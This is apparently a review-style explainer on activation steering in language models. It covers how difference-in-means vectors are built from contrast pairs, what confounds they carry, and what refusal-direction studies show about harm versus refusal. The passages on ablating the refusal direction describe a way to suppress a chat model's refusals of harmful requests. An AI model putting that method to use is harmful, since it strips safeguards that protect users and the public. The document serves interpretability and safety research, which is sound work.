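# What contrast pairs encode about refusal and factuality, and how far the resulting steering directions transfer

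## How a steering direction is made from contrast pairs

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector to its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs. The model's weights and the user's prompt stay the same. Researchers have used steering to make chat models refuse more or less often, to make their answers more or less factual, and to change topic, tone and apparent personality. To make the vector, they usually run the model on examples that have some property and on examples that lack it, average the activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. It is much harder to know which property the difference captures, and whether the vector will still work on prompts, datasets or models other than those that produced it.

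### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96). Each token enters as a vector, its embedding. Each layer reads the current vector, computes an output from it, and adds that output back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the name "residual stream" for the running total, which is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Parts of each layer called attention heads also move information from one token's stream to another's, so the vector at the end of a sentence can carry information about the beginning.

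An activation is the vector at one token and one layer. It has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space, ignoring its length. Each layer passes information to later layers by adding to the activation, and this makes steering possible because a vector that an experimenter adds at layer 13 reaches the later layers just as if an earlier layer had added it.

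Chat models still work by continuing a sequence of tokens, so software has to turn each conversation into a single sequence. It does this by inserting control tokens that mark who is speaking, in a pattern called the chat template. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, shows two chat models built on the same base model that mark the user's turn differently. Many templates also put tokens after the user's request, such as a marker that closes the user's turn and another that opens the assistant's. These post-instruction tokens are the same whatever the user asked. By the time the model reaches them, it has processed the whole request and is about to produce the first word of its reply, so much of the work on refusal records activations there.

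### From two sets of examples to one vector

The procedure starts with two sets of examples. For refusal, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used 128 harmful instructions from published safety test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, and kept 32 more of each for validation. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) follows the same procedure with 450 of each. Sets this small are enough because the method only takes averages and involves no training.

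The next step is to record the model's activations, which requires choosing a layer and a token. Arditi and colleagues recorded every layer at every post-instruction token. *COSMIC* (2025), a later method for finding refusal directions, uses the last five positions, on the reasoning that activations there hold less of the request's specific content and more of the model's preparation for its first word. Choosing a different token could produce a different vector from the same examples. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the template. According to their online summary, activations at the end of the instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the template cluster by whether the model refuses.

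The subtraction gives the difference in means:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} a(x)$$

Here $D^+$ is the set of examples with the property, $D^-$ is the contrasting set, $|D^+|$ and $|D^-|$ are their sizes, and $a(x)$ is the activation for example $x$ at the chosen layer and token. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses this form of the formula, for two separate sets. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses matched pairs, subtracting within each pair and then averaging the differences. Both versions give the same vector for the same examples, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Pairing helps when choosing the examples, because if two texts differ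 in only one property, the difference between their activations reflects little else.

Recording at several layers and tokens produces many candidate vectors. A model with 32 layers, read at five positions, yields 160. The candidate that scores best on the examples used to compute them will look better than it is, so careful studies choose on held-out data. Arditi and colleagues scored each candidate on their validation requests by how strongly it controlled refusal and how little it otherwise disturbed the model. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used 40% of each dataset to compute the vector, 10% to pick the layer and 50% for testing. Panickssery and colleagues were less strict, comparing layers on the same 50 held-out questions they used to measure the effect. Their choice of layer 13 for the smallest Llama 2 chat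 model still holds up, since Tan and colleagues picked the same layer using a separate validation set.

The last step adds the vector to the residual stream during a new run:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the activation at the chosen layer and $\alpha$ the steering strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) puts extraction and addition into a single line, which is a fair picture of how little machinery there is.

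Values of $\alpha$ are hard to compare between studies. If $v$ keeps its natural length, $\alpha = 1$ moves an activation by the distance between the two averages, and Tan and colleagues use values between $-1.5$ and $1.5$ on that scale. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* rescales the difference to length one, so the same $\alpha$ moves the activation by a different distance. Arditi and colleagues also add the vector at every token, whereas Panickssery and colleagues add it at every token after the prompt and Tan and colleagues only at the last token. Any vector degrades the text if it is added too strongly. Panickssery and colleagues found that both an automatic grader and human readers judged quality to be lower at large multipliers, so they restricted their range. Any large disturbance changes a model's output somehow, so *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026)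 uses random vectors of matched length as a control. It also fixes direction, layer, position and strength before scoring any test answers.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the activations for two harmful requests are (3,1) and (5,1), and those for two harmless requests are (1,1) and (1,3). The harmful average is (4,1), the harmless average is (1,2), and the difference is (3,−1). Adding this difference to the harmless activation (1,1) gives (4,0) at full strength and (2.5,0.5) at half strength. The full-strength result is near the harmful average but not equal to it, because every activation moves by the same amount and (1,1) did not start at the harmless average. The −1 in the difference arises only because one of the harmless requests happened to have a 3 in its second coordinate. That coordinate might relate to harm, or to the request's length or topic, and the subtraction keeps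 it in every case.

### What adding and removing can prove

If adding a vector makes a model refuse harmless requests that it would otherwise answer, the vector's direction is sufficient to cause refusal. The model still may not rely on that direction when it refuses without intervention. Ablation tests whether it does by removing the component of the activations that lies along the direction and leaving the rest unchanged. If the model then stops refusing, the direction was necessary for refusal.

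A direction can be sufficient for refusal without being necessary. If a model had two independent routes to refusal, activating either one would make it refuse, but removing one would not stop it from refusing. Arditi and colleagues report that in each of 13 open chat models, a single direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

*Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and controlling concepts inside models, describes a stricter test of whether a direction is sufficient, which is to remove the concept completely, add the candidate direction back, and check whether performance recovers. Most steering studies only add the direction to an intact model, which is weaker evidence because the rest of the model may contribute to the effect.

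### Where the contrast sits

The two sides of a contrast can differ in the request. Arditi and colleagues compare harmful instructions with harmless ones. They later tested the vector on separate prompts of the same two kinds, such as a request for a defamatory article about a president and one for three health benefits of yoga. In a contrast like this, the harmful and harmless texts are not matched one to one, and they differ in topic, wording and what the model is about to do.

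The contrast can also be in the answer, with the request held fixed. Panickssery and colleagues give the model a question with two options, one showing the behaviour of interest and the other its opposite, and append either "(A)" or "(B)", so the two texts differ in a single token. The resulting vector could encode the difference between the letters A and B rather than the behaviour, so Tan and colleagues randomise which letter stands for the behaviour to make the letters cancel in the average. The classic pair for factuality comes from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), which follows the question "Are cats mammals?" with "Yes" in one text and "No" in the other. In both designs the model reads an answer supplied by the experimenter, which is quite different from giving that answer itself.

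Panickssery and colleagues also used their format for refusal, with multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 wrote. They therefore derived their refusal vector by comparing two answers to the same question, while Arditi and colleagues compared two kinds of request. There is no reason to assume that the two refusal vectors are the same.

The last place to put the contrast is the instruction. *Representation Engineering* tells a model to be honest in one run and dishonest in the other, but shows it the same true statements both times, so the text at the recorded tokens is identical and only the earlier instruction differs. More recent work on personality traits lets the model write its own replies. *Persona Matters* (2026) puts 20 questions to a model under opposite system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation), with five wordings of each, and averages the activations over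 the whole reply. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) does much the same for 53 traits. Because the replies also differ in content and vocabulary, these vectors reflect differences in both the instruction and the answer. The instructions themselves can also differ in more than the intended trait. For truthfulness, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a request for an accurate factual summary of an event with a request to make up plausible-sounding details about it, so the prompts also differ in whether the model is to summarise or invent.

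### Probes, AUROC, cosine similarity and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from a model's activations. Unlike steering, it doesn't change the model. A difference in means can be used as a probe by multiplying each coordinate of an activation by the matching coordinate of the vector and adding up the products. A high total suggests that the request is harmful. With the vector (3,−1) from the example above, the harmful requests score 8 and 14 and the harmless ones 2 and 0.

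Probes are usually graded by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A perfect probe gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. In the example, every harmful request outscores every harmless one, so the AUROC is 1. If we add a third harmless request at (4,1), it scores 11, which is higher than one of the harmful requests. Five of the six comparisons between a harmful and a harmless request are then correct, so the AUROC drops to 0.83. A high AUROC means that the probe can read the information, but testing whether the model uses it requires addition and ablation.

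Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, (3,−1) and (1,0) have a cosine similarity of about 0.95. A similarity of 0.3 would look weak in two dimensions, but in several thousand dimensions it is far more than chance would give, because two random vectors there almost always have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Even at 0.3, most of each vector lies outside the direction of the other.

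A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers inspect the texts on which each feature is active and label it, for example with a topic or a tone. They can then use the autoencoder to break a steering vector down into these features.

### Where the method came from

Researchers were adding and subtracting vectors to change meaning before chat models existed. With word vectors from the early 2010s, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", and researchers working on images found a direction that adds a smile to a face. Researchers found the first steering vectors for language models by running a separate optimisation for each one.

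In December 2022, Burns and colleagues used contrast pairs to find out what a model has learned about the truth of a statement without relying on its output or on human labels. Their method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and does the same for "No", which removes the crude difference between the two words. It then trains a linear probe to give the two answers probabilities that sum to one and are not both a half. Across ten datasets it averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), a reply to this work, suggests that much of the accuracy came from the contrast pairs and that the consistency requirement may have mattered little.

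Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made steering vectors without search. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and scaled the difference. When they added it to the activations for "I hate you because", the model continued the prompt affectionately. A vector for weddings, added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, raised the share of completions that discussed weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. Inference-time intervention, which shifts selected attention heads towards truthful answers, was developed independently in the same year. *Representation Engineering* followed in October 2023 and used small sets of examples instead of a single pair. It usually took the main axis of variation among the paired differences rather than their mean, though the mean also performed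 well in its own comparison. Two months later, Panickssery and colleagues averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs, because they thought a single pair was too noisy and too inconsistent across behaviours. Most of the studies above use or adapt their method, contrastive activation addition.

Why steering works is still unsettled, as Bigelow and colleagues note. They propose that steering shifts the probability a model assigns to a concept before it reads any evidence, while examples in the prompt supply the evidence. Their equations predicted Llama-3.1-8B's answers under varying amounts of steering and examples, with a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data. They tested five personas using yes-or-no questions, but did not test refusal or factual accuracy.

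## What the average difference between two sets of examples contains

A difference in means contains every property whose average differs between the two sets, even if a researcher calls the result a refusal vector or a truth vector. Any of these properties other than the intended one is a confound.

A simple model makes the point exact. Suppose an activation is the sum of a fixed part $b$, one term for each property $k$, and noise:

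$$a(x) = b + \sum_k c_k(x)\,u_k + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $u_k$ is the direction for property $k$ and $c_k(x)$ is how strongly example $x$ has it. Subtracting one average from the other cancels $b$ and leaves

$$v = \sum_k \left(\bar{c}_k^{\,+} - \bar{c}_k^{\,-}\right) u_k + \text{noise}$$

where $\bar{c}_k^{\,+}$ and $\bar{c}_k^{\,-}$ are the averages of $c_k$ over the two sets. A property drops out only if those two averages are equal. Using more examples shrinks the noise, but a property that differs systematically between the sets stays at full size however many examples there are. Real activations may not add up this neatly, but the subtraction has no other means of telling the intended property from the rest.

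### An example on three axes

Suppose a toy model's activations have three coordinates, for harm, refusal and question form (positive for questions, negative for commands). If harmful requests average (4,3,1) and harmless ones (0,0,−1), the difference is (4,3,2). Its cosine similarity is 0.74 with the harm axis, 0.56 with refusal and 0.37 with question form. A researcher would call it a harm direction or a refusal direction depending on which they were studying, but adding it moves an activation along all three axes.

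Question form is easy to remove from the difference. If the two sets contain the same proportion of questions, the difference becomes (4,3,0). Its cosine with refusal rises to 0.60 and its cosine with harm rises to 0.80, but the ratio of harm to refusal is still 4 to 3, so refusal is no better separated from harm.

Matching the wording more closely cannot change that ratio, because the model refused every harmful request in this dataset and answered every harmless one. Separating harm from refusal requires harmful requests that the model answered, or harmless ones that it refused. Suppose question form is matched, so that the harmless requests average (0,0,0), and the harmful requests that the model answered average (4,0,0). The difference between these averages is (4,0,0), which contains only harm. Subtracting the answered harmful average from the refused harmful average, (4,3,0), gives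 (0,3,0), which isolates refusal. One kind of exception is enough here only because the example assumes that harm and refusal add independently. If a model represented refusal of harmless requests differently from refusal of harmful ones, the researcher would need all four combinations of harm and refusal.

Studies of real models use the same kinds of exception to separate harm from refusal. Factuality has a similar problem, because a set of true and false statements can mix truth with polarity (whether the sentence contains a negation).

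### Confounds that researchers have measured

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a deliberately introduced confound weakens a steering vector. The experiment used ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark scored from 0 to 2, with instructions sorted into five topics. One set of examples kept the natural mix of topics, and another of the same size drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. The vector was the average activation for the target concept minus the average across all concepts, which is closely related to the difference in means. With the skewed examples, its score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and its cosine with the topic direction was 0.849, so topic made up about 72% of its squared length. Using topic labels to remove that direction raised the score to 0.583, which shows that the skewed vector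 still contained the concept, mixed with a larger topic component.

An answer label can get into a vector in the same way. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The model answered "entailment" every time, so it was right on almost all the rules where the second sentence follows (if Alice is a friend of Bob, then Bob is a friend of Alice) and wrong on all 4,957 contradictions (if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice). To fix this, Yuan and Vlachos computed the difference between average activations on successes and on failures. But the successes were all entailments and the failures all contradictions, so the vector also captured the difference between the two labels.

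The vector raised accuracy to 100% when applied only to the failing rules. On rules the model had already mastered, it cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model marked 298 of 500 entailments as contradictions. A constant bonus for one label matched the vector's accuracy exactly on three other reasoning tests. The vector had its full effect when Yuan and Vlachos applied it only at the token for the final label, and no effect when they applied it only during the model's written reasoning. These results are good evidence that the vector adds a constant push towards one answer.

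Their results on steering strength are less clear. They write that no strength restores contradictions without damaging entailments, yet in their sweep, accuracy on the original benchmark is 100% at strengths from 0.25 to 1 and drops sharply only at 1.5. Even if the sweep is right, it does not show that steering repairs the model, because a small constant push away from "entailment" could sort every item correctly if the model already leaned less strongly towards that answer on the contradictions. Yuan and Vlachos raise the same concern about safety, where a vector might only make the wording of a refusal more likely.

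A vector can also change whether the model commits to an answer at all, which matters for any study of refusal. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, found this with BBQ, a test of social stereotypes that offers a stereotyped answer, an alternative and "unknown". When the context is ambiguous, "unknown" is correct, and the bias score is

$$s = (\text{share of items answered}) \times (2p - 1)$$

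where $p$ is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. A model that always picks "unknown" gets a score of zero, the ideal result, whatever its preferences. Li and colleagues took the difference between activations on stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers and removed that direction from Qwen2.5-7B. The score fell in all 11 categories. When the context did settle the answer, a second score that counts only committed answers fell in just 8 of them. In a six-category test, 20.8% of 1,500 items with a definite answer switched to "unknown", which was wrong for every one of them. The contrast direction had a cosine of only −0.016 with the direction that most directly shifts the model's preference between the two groups.

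The confound depends on the model. Llama-3.2-3B answered about as often as before, and its second score fell in all six categories tested. In 17% of 99 configurations, a fall in answering explained more than half of the change in the ambiguous score. Steering therefore often did change the preference, but identifying when it did requires a separate count of "unknown" answers.

Multiple-choice pairs also differ in the position of the answer. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) builds a steering vector from position alone, by grouping activations according to the predicted answer letter and subtracting the averages. Tan and colleagues had randomised the letters to cancel this difference, but their vectors still worked better when the desired answer had a particular letter, which was B for a dataset about accepting correction and A for one about self-awareness. Where the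 answers were "Yes" and "No", the vectors generally worked better towards "Yes". Balancing the letters can remove position from the vector, but it doesn't stop a model from responding more strongly to the vector when the desired answer has a particular letter, because the vector's effect also depends on the input.

### Why a sparse autoencoder can misread the vector

Putting a finished steering vector through a sparse autoencoder can give a misleading list of the vector's features. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, compared a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) from the model Gemma 2 2B with a vector of zeros, which contains no features. Four of the five strongest features were the same for both, and the top one scored 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zeros.

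This happens because a sparse autoencoder learns from ordinary activations, which share some large components whatever the text is about, and it learns a fixed bias that offsets them. Subtracting one average from another cancels these shared components, so the bias has nothing to offset and activates features by itself. Making the vector longer does not restore the missing components.

A second problem is that a sparse autoencoder can use only positive amounts of each feature, while representing a difference requires negative amounts of whatever is more common in the contrasting set. Of the features active on either side of the corrigibility pairs, 51.2% were more active on the negative side, and the autoencoder gives such features a value of zero. It can also represent a negative component as a positive amount of a different feature that points roughly the opposite way. One feature in the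 study had a strong negative component in the steering vector, so a second feature, with a cosine of −0.82 to the first, appeared strongly positive although it was rarely active on either set of prompts. In the three-axis example, if the harmless requests had contained more questions than the harmful ones, the difference would be (4,3,−2), and an autoencoder might decompose it into harm, refusal and an irrelevant feature that happens to point away from question form.

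Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the two sets separately and then subtracting, which keeps the inputs normal and allows negative values but doubles the opportunities for error. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, instead train a small autoencoder on the differences. They sampled 8,192 unsafe and 8,192 safe prompt-response pairs, matched each activation from the unsafe set with a similar one from the safe set, and trained the autoencoder to find the recurring parts of the differences. Their "unsafe" vector contained components for rejecting requests, and removing these changed the steered model's behavior. This is direct evidence of a mixture, but it may understate how mixed such vectors are. The researchers use language models to name each component and keep those relevant to the positive dataset, so they could discard a confound that nobody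 expected.

### Different vectors can produce the same behaviour

If the contents of a vector are hard to read, its effects might seem a better guide. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that effects cannot identify a vector, because infinitely many vectors have the same ones. For a small change to the activation $h$, the output scores $o$ respond almost linearly:

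$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

where $J$, the Jacobian, is the matrix that records how much each output score changes with each coordinate of the activation. If some vector $v_0$ has no effect, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v + v_0$ produces the same output as $v$. In the three-axis example, if the output depended only on harm and refusal, then (4,3,0), (4,3,2) and (4,3,−50) would all do the same thing. Testing behaviour could not reveal which of them the model itself uses.

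The algebra is right, but it needs a single $v_0$ that has no effect on any of the prompts. Because $J$ changes from prompt to prompt, such a vector may not exist. The study also does not measure $J$. It finds the directions in which activations vary over 200 prompts and assumes that the remaining directions have no effect, which the paper acknowledges is unverified. Pushing activations along a direction in which they seldom move can still change the output. Also, with one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can cover at most 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so most of the space would show no variation in any model.

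Adding random vectors at right angles to the steering vector had a negligible effect on measured behaviour but changed the next-token scores substantially. Classifier scores for five traits changed by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. But when the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it moved the next-token scores 0.54 to 1.05 times as far as steering itself had.

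The study compares this movement with the movement caused by replacing the steering vector with a random one, and takes ratios below 1 as evidence of equivalence. But adding a perpendicular vector changes the intervention by one vector length, while replacing the steering vector with a random one changes it by about √2 lengths. If every direction mattered equally, the ratio would still be about 0.71, and Qwen's ratios are close to that, at 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's ratios, at 0.47 to 0.68, are more consistent with some directions having weak effects. In another of the study's tests, the difference for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations, which the study attributes to noisy classifiers.

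The evidence better supports the weaker claim that clearly different vectors can have about the same effect on a model. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes vectors trained to make a model treat a codename such as "City 12345" as a real place such as London. Vectors trained from different random starts had low cosine similarity to one another. They were also far from the plain difference between activations for the real name and the codename, even though that difference steered well at early layers.

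When steering succeeds, some part of the vector produces the intended effect. The vector may still differ from the model's own direction for the concept, and its other components may have unwanted effects. For example, two vectors that raise the refusal rate equally may have quite different effects on tone or accuracy, which a test of refusal alone would miss.

### What each remedy leaves uncorrected

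Most remedies involve choosing the examples more carefully to keep confounds out. The simplest is to change as little text as possible. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 subjects for each concept. Topic, grammar and number of words are the same within each pair. The pairs still contain every difference between "happy" and "sad" as words, including how common each one is and what usually follows it. A single template also cannot show whether the vector captures happiness in general or only the word "happy" at the end of a short sentence.

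In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) list length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as common accidental differences between contrasting prompts. To steer a model from "treasury" to "bank", they contrast prompts that ask it to guess a word from the clues "money, finance, teller, account" with prompts that give the clues "money, finance, bonds, reserve". Filters for leaked answers, unequal length and other faults leave about 130 of every 500 pairs. The resulting vectors were fairly precise, averaging 1.28 out of 2 at bringing out the target word in sentences that suited it and 0.18 in unrelated ones. One filter discards pairs if a probe cannot tell the two sides apart with an AUROC of at least 0.70. This filter would also keep pairs that the probe separates by a confound rather than by meaning.

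Another design keeps the question fixed and varies the model's response to it. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) study verbalised confidence, the percentage a model gives when asked how sure it is. They ask the model each question under 11 framings designed to raise or lower that number. For each question, they take the average activation where the stated confidence was above 75%, subtract the average where it was below 25%, and then average these differences over questions. Topic and difficulty cancel because every comparison is within one question.

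The design does not control for the framing of the prompt, although Miao and Ungar say it does. One low-confidence framing describes the model as extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities, while a high-confidence one describes it as a capable problem solver, so the two sets of examples contain different kinds of instructions. A vector from mathematics questions also changed stated confidence on three other datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, confidence went from 3.6% to 76.2% as the steering strength rose from −0.75 to 0.75. These results rule out a vector tied to mathematics, but the vector could still carry the wording of the instructions.

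Contrasts with the same label, such as "confidence", can also give different directions depending on the task in the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction from low to high confidence had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26 with the direction for accuracy when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem.

As in the three-axis example, researchers can balance a confound by collecting examples of every combination of the confound and the intended property, then weighting each combination equally. Some studies of refusal use requests written in matched sets of four for this purpose. Yuan and Vlachos also recommend balancing successes and failures by label, but they lacked the data to do this for their main model because it had no correct contradictions. Similarly, a chat model that refuses nearly every harmful request leaves few accepted ones to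 use, and those may be unusual in other ways, such as being vague or only mildly harmful. Balancing also corrects only for confounds that researchers have thought of. As the answer-letter example shows, it equalises averages without making the vector work equally well on every input.

Projection, applied after the subtraction, removes the part of the vector that lies along an unwanted direction, which must first be estimated. Li and colleagues tried projecting out an axis for non-committal answers, but it made no difference. Projection can also remove some of the concept. If the concept and the confound have a cosine of 0.6, removing the confound's direction leaves the concept's component at 0.8 of its original length, so steering equally hard requires a higher strength.

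The method of Xenos and colleagues does not need a label for the confound. It compares how widely activations spread in each direction for the target concept and for other concepts:

$$A = S_{\text{target}} - r\,\bar{S}_{\text{others}}$$

where each $S$ is a matrix of spread around the average of all concepts, $\bar{S}_{\text{others}}$ is its mean over the other concepts, and $r$ sets how heavily to penalise shared variation. The method keeps the directions in which $A$ is largest and drops the rest of the steering vector. On the topic-skewed examples it scored 0.543, and its cosine with the topic direction was only 0.071. It also helped on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For Gemma-2-9B, a combined score for truthful and informative answers was 79.5 without steering, 84.8 with a plain difference in means and 92.2 with the new method. The correction depends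 on other concepts whose examples vary in the same nuisance. If only the refusal examples came from a dataset with odd formatting, the formatting would count as part of refusal and stay in the vector.

The last remedy, proposed in *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026), is to take the refused and answered requests from the fine-tuning examples that taught the model to refuse. The paper tests this on Tülu-3-8B, whose fine-tuning data are public, with vectors from seven safety datasets. Each vector's score is the share of test prompts it could switch between refusal and compliance at some strength, averaged over the two directions of switching. Vectors from the three datasets used in Tülu's own training scored 0.924 to 0.990, and those from the other four scored 0.730 to 0.977.

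Bodin and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same base model but is not known to have trained on any of the seven datasets. The datasets ranked in nearly the same order, and the average advantage of Tülu's three was larger, at 0.090 against 0.066 on Tülu itself. Examples that Tülu's developers had left out of training (0.928) also worked as well as examples from the same source that they had included (0.924). So the three datasets make good steering vectors, but there is little sign that this is because the model trained on them. Much of their advantage comes from comparison with one weak outside dataset, Do-Not-Answer. Without it, the advantage on Tülu shrinks to about 0.01. The score also measures only how well a vector changes refusal, so a vector that mixes harm with refusal could still score very well.

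## What harmful and harmless requests encode

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the average difference in activations between the two kinds of request could represent harm, refusal or both. Arditi and colleagues computed this difference in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and most later work on refusal starts from their result. They called the difference a refusal direction because adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse. They did not claim to know what it represents, and mentioned "harm" and "danger" as other possible readings.

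### What "mediated by a single direction" means

Arditi and colleagues added each model's refusal direction while it responded to 100 new harmless requests, and the models began to refuse. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga. Removing the direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests, so the models' ordinary refusals also depended on it.

"Mediated" means that a harmful request causes a refusal through this direction, so changing the activation along one line is enough to turn refusal on or off. This is a strong claim, because an activation in these models has thousands of dimensions and refusal could have depended on many of them.

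Even if the claim is true, the direction may contain more than refusal. The mixed vector (4,3,0) from the three-axis example, with 4 parts harm to 3 parts refusal, would pass both tests, because adding it raises refusal and removing it takes away both refusal and harm. The claim also covers only refusals of harmful requests in the models tested. Refusals for other reasons may use different directions, as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found for 11 categories, and a direction from one language or model may not work in another. Other directions could also do the same job, and Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof.

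### Cones and independent directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other directions by optimisation. Instead of averaging activations, they started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until it controlled refusal while leaving the answers to harmless requests nearly unchanged. They then extended the search from single vectors to cones. A cone of $N$ dimensions contains every vector of the form

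$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

where the $b_i$ are at right angles to one another and at least one $\lambda_i$ is above zero. With $N = 2$, the cone is the quarter of a plane between $b_1$ and $b_2$. If the search succeeds, every vector in the cone controls refusal.

They found such cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. Five is a generous count, because when they checked each cone by sampling 256 vectors from it, more of the samples worked poorly as the number of dimensions rose, especially in the smaller Qwen models. Cones still help explain why refusal vectors from different studies can look different. The vector in the middle of a five-dimensional cone has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with each $b_i$, and the $b_i$ have a similarity of zero with one another.

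Vectors at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at a right angle to the difference in means, but intervening on either one changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that removing one direction leave the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. Several directions closely approximated this condition and still controlled refusal much better than random vectors did, though the effect shrank with each additional direction. Their effects also added up when combined, which Wollschläger and colleagues take as evidence of separate mechanisms.

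That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all the new directions to reproduce example replies, which they generated by steering each model with its difference in means. The directions may therefore be several ways of producing one kind of refusal, and the paper lists the shared targets as a limitation. Optimisation can also find directions that a model seldom uses. Wollschläger and colleagues constructed text that changed how strongly one independent direction was active, but because they optimised the text for that purpose, it is weak evidence about ordinary requests.

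A side effect of removing the difference in means gives better evidence about what it contains. Removing it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, by 3 to 8 points in seven models, while removing the optimised direction lowered them about 40% less on average. The average difference between harmful and harmless requests therefore seems to include something that matters for truthful answers but isn't needed for refusal.

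### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the template

Zhao and colleagues tried to separate harm from refusal by comparing activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the chat template that follows it. The model has the same information about the request at both positions. They chose these positions because they had noticed that models refuse harmful requests much less often when the template tokens after the request are missing, which suggests that models partly compute refusal at those tokens.

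They sorted plain requests, without any disguise or special prompting, into four groups: harmful and refused, harmless and accepted, harmful but accepted, and harmless but refused. The first two groups are the normal cases, and their averages serve as reference points. The score for an activation $h$ is

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

where each $\mu$ is the average activation for one normal group. A positive score means that $h$ is closer to the refused harmful requests. As in the three-axis example, only the exceptions can show whether the score follows harm or refusal.

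At the last token of the request, the model's hidden states grouped requests by harm. Harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to the harmful ones it refused, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless ones it accepted. At the end of the template, the hidden states grouped these misclassified requests by whether the model had accepted or refused them. Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison at every post-instruction token and at the three tokens before them. The last token of the request was the only position where both kinds of misclassified request were grouped by harm in all the models they tested, which were from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families.

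Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the clusters at the end of the template. The model may misjudge whether some requests are harmful, and so accept some harmful ones and refuse some harmless ones. The activations at the end of the template could then still represent harm as the model mistakenly assesses it. Choosing between the explanations requires changing the activations and observing the effect.

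### The reply inversion test

The harmfulness direction is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones at the last token of the request. The refusal direction is a difference in means at the end of the template. Adding either one makes the models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals does not distinguish the two directions.

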